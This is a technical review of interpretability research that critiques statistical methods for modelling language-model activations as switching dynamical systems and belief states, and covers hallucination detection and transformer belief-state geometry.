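Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activation at each sentence boundary while eight models answered questions from several benchmarks. This gave about 9,800 reasoning traces and 40,000 steps between sentences. They discarded steps shorter than a threshold to reduce jitter.

Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear map by least squares, with a penalty on large entries. It predicted the next sentence's activation with an $R^2$ of about 0.51. The distribution of its errors had several separate peaks, which neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution could fit, so they concluded that reasoning switches between regimes. They then projected the errors onto 40 principal components and fitted mixtures of normal distributions. Two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters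 suggested four regimes.

The full model is a switching linear dynamical system:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_{s_t}V^\top h_t + b_{s_t}\right) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation after sentence $t$, and the columns of $V$ are the 40 components. The hidden regime $s_t$ selects the matrix $M$, the offset $b$ and the noise covariance. Expectation maximization estimates these and the probabilities of moving between regimes. The 40 components capture about 50% of the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 partly to keep the computation manageable, so it is not an estimate of the number of shared modes.

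They also tested simpler versions on held-out data:

| Version | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear map, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant step | 0.35 |

The paper also reports a held-out score of 0.68 for the full model. The difference between 0.74 and 0.58 is the fairest measure of what switching adds, because both versions use the same 40 components.

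Slowly changing text could produce the single map's score. If every coordinate correlates at $\rho$ between neighbouring sentences, the best single multiplier has an $R^2$ of $\rho^2$, and predicting no change has an $R^2$ of $2\rho - 1$. For $\rho = 0.71$ these are 0.50 and 0.42. The copying unit from the earlier two-system example, which has no memory, would get the same scores if its input had this correlation.

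The gain from switching depends on how the analyst infers the regime. The prediction formula uses only sentences up to $t$, but Carson and Reisizadeh say they used forward-backward inference, which normally uses later sentences too. The inferred regime would then contain information about the activation being predicted. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 at random at every step, and the fitted model has one regime for each value. A forecast from earlier steps can't do better than an $R^2$ of 0, but regimes inferred from the whole trace would give an $R^2$ of 1.

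### What the four regimes could be

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down, putting together an answer, exploring, or getting stuck in a failure loop. They do not report checking these interpretations against labelled sentences.

The regimes could just be types of sentence. If some sentences calculate, others explain, and the two types occur in random order, a single map would leave two clusters of errors, but knowing the current type would not help predict the next one. Equal rows in the transition matrix would show this, but the paper does not give the matrix for the four regimes.

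Other features of the data could produce clusters. Carson and Reisizadeh describe fitting the model to the whole corpus, which mixes language models and benchmarks, so a cluster could correspond to one language model or one kind of question. Discarding short steps could also contribute. For example, in one dimension, removing everything between −10 and 10 from a single bell curve leaves two separate peaks.

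They also tested whether the fitted dynamics transfer to other tasks and models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on Llama's answers to general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's mathematics. The last score is surprising because the coordinates of two separately trained models have no common meaning, and the paper describes no method for aligning them. A rule that mostly keeps the previous state would transfer between models because it works in any coordinates.

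In a further experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 3,000 longer traces from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, pairing ordinary traces with ones into which they had inserted misleading prompts. After each sentence, they asked the language model whether a false claim was true. A three-regime model predicted whether the language model would eventually accept the claim with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. In their table, the accuracies are 55% and 52% for a linear model and 68% and 65% for a recurrent network, but the text gives higher figures for these baselines. The misleading prompts greatly increased the probability of entering the regime in which the language model accepted the claim. Carson and Reisizadeh caused this change of regime through the text and did not intervene on the activations.

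### Comparing base and reasoning models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* uses a similar switching model to study what fine-tuning for reasoning changes. The researchers compared four base models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. Each model generated its own answers to questions from three mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

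To reduce the activations to a few dimensions, they used CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a network to produce an embedding. It learns to place neighbouring sentences close together and to separate them from distant sentences and from sentences about other problems. For a sentence with embedding $z_t$ and a neighbour with embedding $z_+$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t^\top z_+/\tau)}{\exp(z_t^\top z_+/\tau)+\sum_{-}\exp(z_t^\top z_-/\tau)}.$$

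The sum is over the sentences to be kept apart. All embeddings have length 1, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. The loss is small when the neighbour is much closer than the other sentences.

The researchers preferred CEBRA to PCA because PCA tended to split traces into many short-lived regimes. They also derived a condition under which CEBRA should predict better than PCA. The condition held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models. But it compares upper bounds on the two methods' prediction errors, so the method with the lower bound can still have the higher error. An embedding can also become easier to predict by discarding whatever changes quickly.

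CEBRA's loss rewards similarity between neighbouring sentences, so it could create persistence by itself. To check this, the researchers retrained CEBRA with pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the chance of staying in the same regime fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base version of Qwen-14B and from 0.82 to 0.76 for the reasoning version. The reasoning model remained more persistent than its base model in all 12 comparisons.

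The amount of persistence therefore depends on the projection, but the difference between the models seems more robust. The random pairs are still biased towards features that last for a whole trace, such as the subject of the question. PCA does not have this bias, and the researchers say it shows the same qualitative difference.

### What the persistence measures capture

The researchers define persistence $p$ as the share of steps on which the regime stays the same. They also calculate an effective number of regimes $K$, which equals the actual number if the model uses all of them equally. A third measure, which they call transition structure, is the average distance between the rows of the transition matrix and a row of equal probabilities. For one row with entries $T_j$, the distance is

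$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|T_j-\frac1K\right|.$$

This distance rose in all four pairs of models, and the researchers treat it as their most consistent evidence that fine-tuning reorganises the dynamics. But it mostly repeats the other two measures. If a regime persists with probability $p$ and moves to each other regime with probability at most $1/K$, the distance is $p - 1/K$, whichever regimes it tends to move to. The last column of the table gives the result of this formula for the reported averages.

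| Model | Persistence $p$ | Effective regimes $K$ | Reported distance | $p - 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 0.82 | 4.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 0.78 | 2.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.30 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 0.78 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 0.77 | 5.80 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
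| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 0.74 | 5.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The formula comes within 0.02 of the reported value every time. The distance rose because the reasoning models had more regimes, stayed in them longer, or both. It carries almost no information about the order in which the models used those regimes. Persistence rose clearly in Llama and modestly in the 32-billion-parameter pair, but barely changed in the two smaller Qwen pairs.

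The number of regimes is also hard to compare across models. The researchers chose it with a criterion that allows more regimes when there are more data, and reasoning models usually write more sentences. Too many regimes can lower the measured persistence. For example, splitting one regime into two identical copies and switching between them at random doesn't change how well the fitted model describes the data, but it lowers the persistence from 1 to 0.5. The researchers prove a general version of this result.

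A fairer comparison fixes the number of regimes at five and uses only problems that both models solved. In this comparison, persistence on GSM8K rose from 0.56 to 0.69 in Qwen-1.5B and from 0.71 to 0.90 in Qwen-14B. The average run of a single regime in Qwen-14B grew from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences. Differences in accuracy or in the number of regimes cannot explain these increases.

Differences in trace length might explain differences in persistence. Suppose every trace has four equal blocks, such as setting up the problem, calculating, checking and answering, and each block is one regime. A trace of 10 sentences then stays in the same regime on 6 of its 9 steps, giving a persistence of 0.67. Persistence rises to 0.84 for 20 sentences and 0.92 for 40. A model that wrote longer answers with the same outline would therefore look more persistent even if its internal dynamics were the same.

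When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each trace as a control, the runs became shorter and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear map. This result rules out explanations that ignore sentence order. But shuffling also destroys the answer's outline and the similarity between neighbouring sentences, so the regimes could still reflect either of these.

Each model wrote its own text, so the comparison also mixes differences between the networks with differences between the texts. Running both models on the same text would separate the two. If the base model's activations were as persistent as the reasoning model's when it read the reasoning model's answers, the text would explain the difference.

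The regimes match recognizable types of sentence. Another language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning, and in Qwen-1.5B a single regime contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as checking earlier work. This makes the regimes easier to interpret, but a classifier applied to each sentence separately could produce similar labels.

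Other results from the study fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning creates persistent dynamics. Switching improved $R^2$ by only 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear map on GSM8K and MATH-500, and the improvement was larger for the base model in all six pairs. When the researchers themselves fine-tuned Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces, the number of regimes rose during training but persistence fell.

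### Changing the labels and changing the activations

The researchers fitted the switching model, then applied each regime's linear map to steps that belonged to other regimes, which they call a state-swap ablation. Predictions became much worse, and they took this to show that the regimes are functionally meaningful. But the swap changes only the labels inside the fitted model, not the language model.

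Data without any regimes would pass the same test. Suppose the errors of a single map are normally distributed with variance 1, and an analyst splits the distribution at zero and calls the halves two regimes. Predicting the mean of the correct half gives an $R^2$ of 0.64, while choosing a half at random gives −0.64. The drop comes entirely from using the errors to define the labels.

Among the studies in this section, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* contains the only intervention on activations. The researchers tried to transplant a reasoning model's dynamics into its base model while the base model was writing. Every 20 tokens, they did the following:

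1. Encode the base model's current activation with the reasoning model's CEBRA encoder, and find the nearest regime.
2. Look up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model's transition matrix.
3. Calculate how the predicted next state would change if that regime were almost certain to come next.
4. Convert this change into a direction in activation space, and add a vector of length at most 8 in that direction.

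They tested the method on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, the model solved some of these problems at least once in eight new attempts.

| Benchmark | Qwen-1.5B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60% | 46% |
| MATH-500 | 24% | 33% |
| SVAMP | 22% | Not reported |
| MMLU-Pro | Not reported | 28% |

The researchers compare these results with a baseline that is zero only because of how they selected the problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without any intervention. The researchers don't report a second round of unmodified attempts or a test with random vectors of the same length, so the improvement could come from trying again or from varying the output.

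Even a real improvement would be weak evidence that the dynamics had been transplanted. When regimes have a persistence of about 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the method mostly pushes the model to stay in its current regime. The researchers also added the vector at the last layer of each model. No later layer could carry the change to other positions, so it could affect the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model chose.

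### Predicting failure without explaining it

The regimes could still help identify bad answers. The researchers estimated how often each regime occurred in correct and incorrect traces, then used these estimates in a method called PrefixGuard. PrefixGuard starts four answers, stops each after a quarter of the allowed length, and scores them using the embedding, the regimes and the transitions between regimes. It continues only the answer with the best score, generates some new attempts, and picks a final answer.

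On the selected hard problems, PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency in 11 of 12 settings. Self-consistency takes the most common answer from several attempts. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but each setting had only 18 to 50 problems. The score also combines several signals, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed.

A regime can help predict a failure without causing it. If a model tends to write many hesitant sentences once it has gone wrong, a regime for hesitant sentences will predict wrong answers. But removing that regime's direction from the activations might not change whether the answer is correct.

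### Finding important words with DMD

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) used DMD across the tokens of an input to find which words determine a classifier's answer. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to recognize sentiment, hate speech and fake news, and recorded the output of one layer's MLP at every token. They then subtracted the activation for an empty prompt, which removes some of the effect of the instructions.

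They fitted DMD to the resulting sequence, with delay copies in some versions, and kept five modes $\phi_i$. The score of a token is

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\left|(h_t-h_{t-1})^\top\phi_i\right|}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert},$$

which measures how far the activation moves along the modes when the model reads that token. To evaluate the scores, Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to list the words that mattered for each label and measured how many of them each method found. The baselines were PCA, with the same scoring formula, and two methods that estimate each word's effect on the output, integrated gradients and SHAP. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

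| Task | DMD | PCA | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Positive reviews | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fake news | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

DMD leads PCA by only 0.02 to 0.06, although Joshi and colleagues write that it outperforms the other methods by far. They report the best of four versions of DMD for each dataset. PCA ignores the order of the tokens when it finds its directions, so most of the performance does not depend on a rule for how activations change from one token to the next. Ranking tokens by the length of $h_t - h_{t-1}$ alone would show how much either projection adds.

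GPT-4.1 listed the words that ought to matter, but the fine-tuned model may have used others. A second experiment tests more directly which words the model used, by replacing the highest-ranked words with spaces and measuring how much accuracy falls. The words chosen by PCA caused a larger drop than those chosen by DMD in seven of nine comparisons. DMD caused the smallest drop of the three methods in four of the nine, although the paper says DMD consistently ranks first or second.

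Using the layer above or below made little difference, changing DMD's score by at most 0.02. But masking words changes the input, so it does not test the modes themselves. To learn whether a mode matters, Joshi and colleagues would have to remove its direction from the activations and rerun the later layers. Fitting DMD to shuffled tokens would show whether their order contributes to the ranking.

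### Telling correct answers from hallucinations

A pair of fitted maps can also classify whole answers. Akrout and Wilson (2026) give a theoretical explanation for their earlier results with this method in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*. The method uses embeddings of the tokens in a finished answer, not the hidden activations of the model that wrote it.

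The method reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions and adds nonlinear combinations of these, such as products. It then fits one linear map, $A_c$, to correct answers and another, $A_h$, to hallucinated ones. For a new answer, it sums each map's squared prediction errors to get $S_c$ and $S_h$, then calculates $\sqrt{S_h}-\sqrt{S_c}$. A low value means the hallucination map predicts the sequence relatively well. The method needs only one answer, whereas many other detectors compare several answers to the same question.

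Akrout and Wilson first prove that ignoring the order of the tokens can make the task impossible. Consider two sequences, each with one number per step:

$$z_{t+1}=0.9\,z_t+\xi_t, \qquad\qquad z_{t+1}=-0.9\,z_t+\xi_t.$$

If the noise $\xi_t$ is normal with variance 0.19, the values in both sequences are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier that ignores their order can only guess which sequence they came from. The order makes the sequences easy to tell apart, because the first tends to keep its sign from one step to the next and the second tends to flip it.

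To measure such differences, Akrout and Wilson define the dynamical discriminability

$$\delta^2=\mathbb E\left[\lVert P(A_c-A_h)z_t\rVert^2\right],$$

where $P$ drops the added nonlinear combinations. It is the average squared difference between the two maps' predictions, which is $1.8^2 = 3.24$ in the example. Under their assumptions, the probability of a wrong classification falls exponentially with the length of the answer, and faster when $\delta^2$ is large compared with the noise. If a purely exponential error rate were 10% at 50 tokens, it would be 1% at 100.

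The proof assumes that both systems are stable and linear and that their noise is normal and independent from step to step. Akrout and Wilson checked 80,000 prediction errors on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, and found that a normal distribution fitted them well. This check does not test independence. If errors persist from one token to the next, each new token provides less information than the theory assumes, and accuracy improves more slowly as answers get longer.

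Some discriminability also carries over from one embedding model to another if an approximately linear map plus a constant shift connects their embeddings. The proof gives a lower bound on how much carries over. This bound depends on how much the map shrinks the directions it shrinks most.

These guarantees concern sequences of words, so they would apply equally to answers written by people. A perfect classifier would show that correct and hallucinated answers differ in how their words follow one another, but the difference might be in style or sentence type, and the network could produce both kinds of answer by the same internal process. Testing the classifier on pairs of answers matched for length and style would make it a more convincing hallucination detector, but would still not show how hallucinations arise.

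### Relations between concepts within a step

The switching models describe how one step leads to the next, but leave relations within a step to the noise covariance. A model can represent both kinds of relation explicitly. If the entries of $z_t$ are the strengths of latent concepts, it has the form

$$z_t=Bz_{t-1}+Mz_t+\epsilon_t, \qquad x_t=\mu+Wz_t+r_t.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the time-delayed relations and $M$ holds the same-time relations. For instance, a "France" concept could raise a "Paris" concept at the same token. The relations in $M$ must not form a loop, and the entries of $\epsilon_t$ are independent of one another. Solving for $z_t$ gives

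$$z_t=(I-M)^{-1}Bz_{t-1}+(I-M)^{-1}\epsilon_t.$$

This model is close to the earlier combined model because its same-time relations turn independent shocks into shared ones. When $M = 0$, it becomes an ordinary linear dynamical system whose process noise is independent across concepts.

Covariances alone cannot determine the direction of a same-time relation between two concepts. Suppose concept 1 is a shock of variance 1, and concept 2 is half of concept 1 plus another shock of variance 1. Their variances are 1 and 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. The reverse model, in which concept 1 is 0.4 times concept 2 plus a shock of variance 0.8, gives the same variances and covariance. If the shocks are normal, no amount of data can distinguish the two models.

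Shocks that are not normally distributed can reveal the direction. If both shocks in the first model are 1 or −1 at random, concept 2 takes the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Under the reversed model, the shock to concept 1 would have to be 0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and −0.4 respectively. Concept 2 would then completely determine this shock, but the reversed model requires the two to be independent, so an analyst can reject it. This argument assumes that the concepts are already known. Finding them from the activations requires further assumptions, because the latent coordinates of a linear model are otherwise arbitrary.

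The same three alternatives apply to this kind of fit. A persistent topic can create entries in $B$. A sentence type that raises two concepts together can create an entry in $M$ if the model omits that type. Changing the projection can add or remove relations by mixing concepts. Step length also matters because, with one row per sentence, an early word's influence on a later word in the same sentence looks like a same-time relation.

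An arrow in $M$ also cannot represent a direct effect of one coordinate of the recorded activation on another, because the network computes all the coordinates of a layer's output from the layers below. If "France" appears to raise "Paris" at layer 20, either the effect happened at an earlier layer or both concepts respond to the same words. To distinguish these, an experimenter could remove the "France" direction at an earlier layer and check whether "Paris" becomes weaker at layer 20.

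## Can a transformer track a recurrent state without recurrent computation?

Nobody knows the true latent state behind ordinary text, so it is hard to judge a rule fitted to a language model's activations. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial text from a simple random process. They can then calculate the state that an ideal reader would track, and look for it in a transformer that has learned to predict the text.

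### A belief updated by hand

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. Suppose there are two states. At each step, the process switches states with probability 0.1, then emits "a" or "b". The probability of "a" is 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2.

A reader who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can assign it a probability. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states, given all the tokens so far. Let $p$ be the probability of state 1, which starts at 0.5. If the first token is "a", a possible switch leaves $p$ at 0.5, and Bayes' rule then gives

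$$p = \frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2} = 0.8.$$

If the second token is "b", the possible switch first lowers $p$ to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p = \frac{0.74\times0.2}{0.74\times0.2+0.26\times0.8} \approx 0.416.$$

For any number of hidden states, the update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief written as a row of probabilities. The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $x$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

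This ideal update is recurrent, because each belief depends only on the previous belief and the new token. But the belief is also a function of the whole sequence of tokens, so a network could compute it without passing a belief from one position to the next.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, were the first to find belief states in transformers. They trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal.

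For every input, they recorded the final activation $a$ and calculated the correct belief $b$. They used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that best predict the belief as $b \approx Wa + c$. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

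Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its beliefs are a linear function of the next-token probabilities. The two-state process has the same property, since the probability that the next token is "a" is $0.26+0.48p$. An accurate predictor of such a process must contain the belief in some form.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that encodes whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities but different predictions further ahead. Shai and colleagues did not find the belief geometry in the final layer, but found it when they combined the activations of all layers. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the true belief distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The transformer therefore kept information that was unnecessary for predicting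 the next token.

### Adding up the evidence in parallel

The regression finds the belief but does not reveal how the network computes it. For Mess3, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the computation in a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer approximately calculates

$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left[\Pr(\text{state at } t \mid x_s) - \pi\right].$$

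Here $\pi$ is the long-run distribution over hidden states. Each earlier token contributes a correction, calculated as if that token were the only evidence. The corrections do not depend on one another, so attention can add them all at once.

In the two-state process, an "a" raises the probability of state 1 by 0.3, and this effect shrinks to $0.3\times0.8^k$ after $k$ more steps. The factor 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, $0.9-0.1$. Adding each letter's effect to the initial probability of 0.5 gives $0.5+0.24-0.3=0.44$ for the text "ab", close to the correct 0.416. For "aa" the sum is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct value is 0.919.

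The trained network's attention weights decayed with distance at the rate set by the eigenvalue, almost regardless of which tokens appeared. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the one from the formula but differed from the true belief geometry. The MLP then transformed it into approximately the true geometry. The agreement was best when the tokens gave only weak to moderate evidence about the hidden state.

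The formula also explains why some processes need a second attention head. If the two-state process switched with probability 0.9, the eigenvalue would be −0.8. An "a" would then be evidence for state 1 now, for state 2 one step later and for state 1 two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot alternate the sign of the token's contribution. In the corresponding version of Mess3, a one-head transformer predicted worse and had an incomplete belief geometry. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

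A dynamics model fitted to these activations could describe the state correctly and still misdescribe the computation. In the two-state process, the sum satisfies

$$r_t - \pi = 0.8\,(r_{t-1}-\pi) + u_t,$$

where, for state 1, $u_t$ is 0.3 after an "a" and −0.3 after a "b". If attention followed the formula exactly, a linear dynamical system with the tokens as inputs would fit perfectly and recover the correct eigenvalue. But the network never uses $r_{t-1}$ to calculate $r_t$. It adds up the evidence from the tokens again at every position, so erasing $r_{t-1}$ would leave $r_t$ unchanged.

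### Several hidden factors at once

Text usually depends on more than one hidden variable, such as topic, language and style. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied this case with five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step, each process produced a hidden symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the tokens.

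A joint belief over the five factors has $3^5=243$ entries, which must add up to a fixed total, so it varies in 242 dimensions. Tracking each factor separately takes only two dimensions per factor, or ten in total. This loses no information because the factors are independent, so the joint belief is the product of the separate ones.

After training, 11 principal components explained 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. To locate each factor, the researchers varied its symbols and kept the other four factors fixed. This gave five nearly perpendicular subspaces of about two dimensions each. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

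The models still tended to use separate subspaces when this made their predictions worse. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs about different factors, because the reader doesn't know which tokens are genuine. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better.

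Factor analysis of such activations might recover the combined ten-dimensional space, but it could not identify which directions belong to which factor without a further criterion, because any rotation of the factors fits equally well. The geometry does not show whether the computation is recurrent, because ordinary recurrent networks trained on the same data also tended to learn separate representations, and the smaller ones needed about ten components for 95% of the variance, much like the transformers.

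### Is a description of the state enough?

One reply is that an explanation of a model's behaviour does not have to match how the model computes its outputs. The belief contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. If a model's outputs depend on its belief, then the rule for updating the belief predicts the model's behaviour on new texts more simply than a list of attention weights does.

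Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, turn this argument into a training method. They point out that next-token training does not guarantee belief states in a transformer, because attention can look up earlier tokens. They therefore also trained a small network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token, and trained the transformer to make its activations predictable in this way. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the final-layer activation must be a belief state.

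The small network could then draft several tokens ahead without running the transformer, which checked the drafts afterwards. This made text generation up to 3.3 times faster, so the update rule was accurate enough to be useful. The transformer itself was still not recurrent.

The two kinds of explanation imply different effects of interventions. Suppose an experimenter changes $p$ from 0.8 to 0.2 after the first "a" in the two-state process, and the next token in the fixed text is "b".

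| Quantity | Before the change | After it, recurrent network | After it, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability that the next token is "a" | 64% | 36% | 36%, if the output depends on this belief |
| Belief at the next position, same layer | 0.416 | 0.081 | 0.416 |

Someone who describes the state is committed only to the first row. If they also claim that the network computes recurrently, they must predict a change in the second row too.

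Most experiments have tested the first row. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The researchers then replaced a transformer's represented belief about one agent with the belief from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original prediction and the Bayesian prediction for the new belief. Partial replacements had intermediate effects. This is good evidence that the transformer used the belief, though the method did not work for every process they tried.

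*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tests a more demanding version of this claim. It argues that a represented belief counts as Bayesian only if changing it alters all the related predictions as Bayes' rule requires. In its experiments, changing the belief about a hidden common cause shifted the joint prediction for two of that cause's effects in this way. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires a proposed set of states to have specific causal effects on the output and also to predict transitions in held-out data.

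None of these results shows that one belief causes the next, which the wiring of an ordinary transformer rules out within a layer.

### Belief states in pretrained language models

The transformers above learned directly from the artificial processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six pretrained language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out each process from the prompt without further training. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 letters, linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

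Writing the correct belief into the relevant subspace kept predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made them much worse, so the models used this information. But their predictions were often only as accurate as those of an ideal predictor with a short memory. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median equivalent memory was between 3.4 and 4.7 letters, depending on the family of processes. Balcells and colleagues found that some inner layers contained enough information to predict better than the model's output did.

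Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, asked which algorithm produces such predictions. They first trained a one-layer transformer on a single process. Its output weights almost exactly matched the best predictor that adds up a separate contribution from each of the last eight tokens. This is the same kind of sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found, but limited to eight terms.

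Dai and colleagues then tested Qwen-3-1.7B by replacing part of its activation with the state that each candidate algorithm would have after reading a different text. A state based on the last few tokens changed the predictions most reliably. They conclude that language models approximate the ideal predictor with a short window instead of updating a belief step by step. However, they defined the short-window state as that algorithm's scores for the next token, so it may have changed the predictions more reliably partly because it was already closer to an output.

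Their clearest result is that an activation can contain a belief that the model doesn't use at that layer and position. When the process changed state slowly and its tokens were noisy, regression could recover the belief from the first three layers. Yet replacing the entire activation at one of those layers, at the last position, did not have the expected effect on the prediction, probably because later layers still use information about the original text from the other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also easy to recover, but replacing the activation failed at every layer they tested.

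*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model fine-tuned to make recommendations like a Bayesian assistant. Changing the belief at one position and layer had no effect on the recommendation, but changing it across many tokens and layers did affect it, which suggests that the model stores the information in several places.

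### A recurrent description from outputs alone

A recurrent description can be derived from a model's outputs, without using its activations. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables with a row for each opening text, called a history, and columns for possible continuations. Each entry is the logit of one possible next token after the history and continuation, which is the score that determines that token's probability. In many language models, a table of much lower rank approximated the full one well.

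The link to recurrence follows from how such a table is built. Adding the token "a" to a history gives a new row. Each entry in that row already appears in the old one, under the continuation that begins with "a". Adding a token therefore just selects entries from the old row, which is a linear operation. If the complete table has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers are enough to describe any row, and each token updates these numbers through its own fixed matrix:

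$$z_t = A_{x_t}\,z_{t-1}.$$

Golowich and colleagues prove that tables of exactly low rank correspond to recurrent models of this kind. The result applies to any model whose outputs form such a table, so it doesn't show whether the network itself is recurrent. Real models are only approximately low-rank, and there is no obvious cut-off for $d$. In OLMo-7b, the $k$-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.54}$. If that pattern continued to 10,000 singular values, the first 100 would account for only about 62% of the total sum of squares.

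### How long can the tracking last?

Adding up evidence in parallel works well when old tokens stop mattering. In the two-state process, a token's contribution to the sum falls to about 11% after ten steps. Other states depend on every token, however old. For example, a reader who sees only the last eight tokens of a longer text can't tell whether the whole text contains an even or odd number of "a"s.

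Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that depth limits this kind of tracking because each new state in a chain of updates has to sit in a higher layer than the last. Looping a block of layers adds depth but does not remove the limit.

The limit is less strict when updates can be combined. The belief after four tokens depends on the product $T^{(x_1)}T^{(x_2)}T^{(x_3)}T^{(x_4)}$. A network could multiply the first pair and the second pair at the same time, then multiply the two results. Combining 1,024 updates this way takes ten rounds instead of 1,024. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that, for a broad class of tracking problems, the number of layers needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. They add that the proofs show a solution exists but don't show that training will find it.

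A transformer can also compute a state in too deep a layer for it to be useful at later tokens. Mozer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemma2-9B was given a text about a man who took his fishing pole to the "bank". Only deep layers represented the word as a riverbank, so the lower layers at later tokens could not use that meaning, which caused errors in later answers. A model can avoid this problem by writing "riverbank", which makes the meaning available to the lowest layers at every later position.
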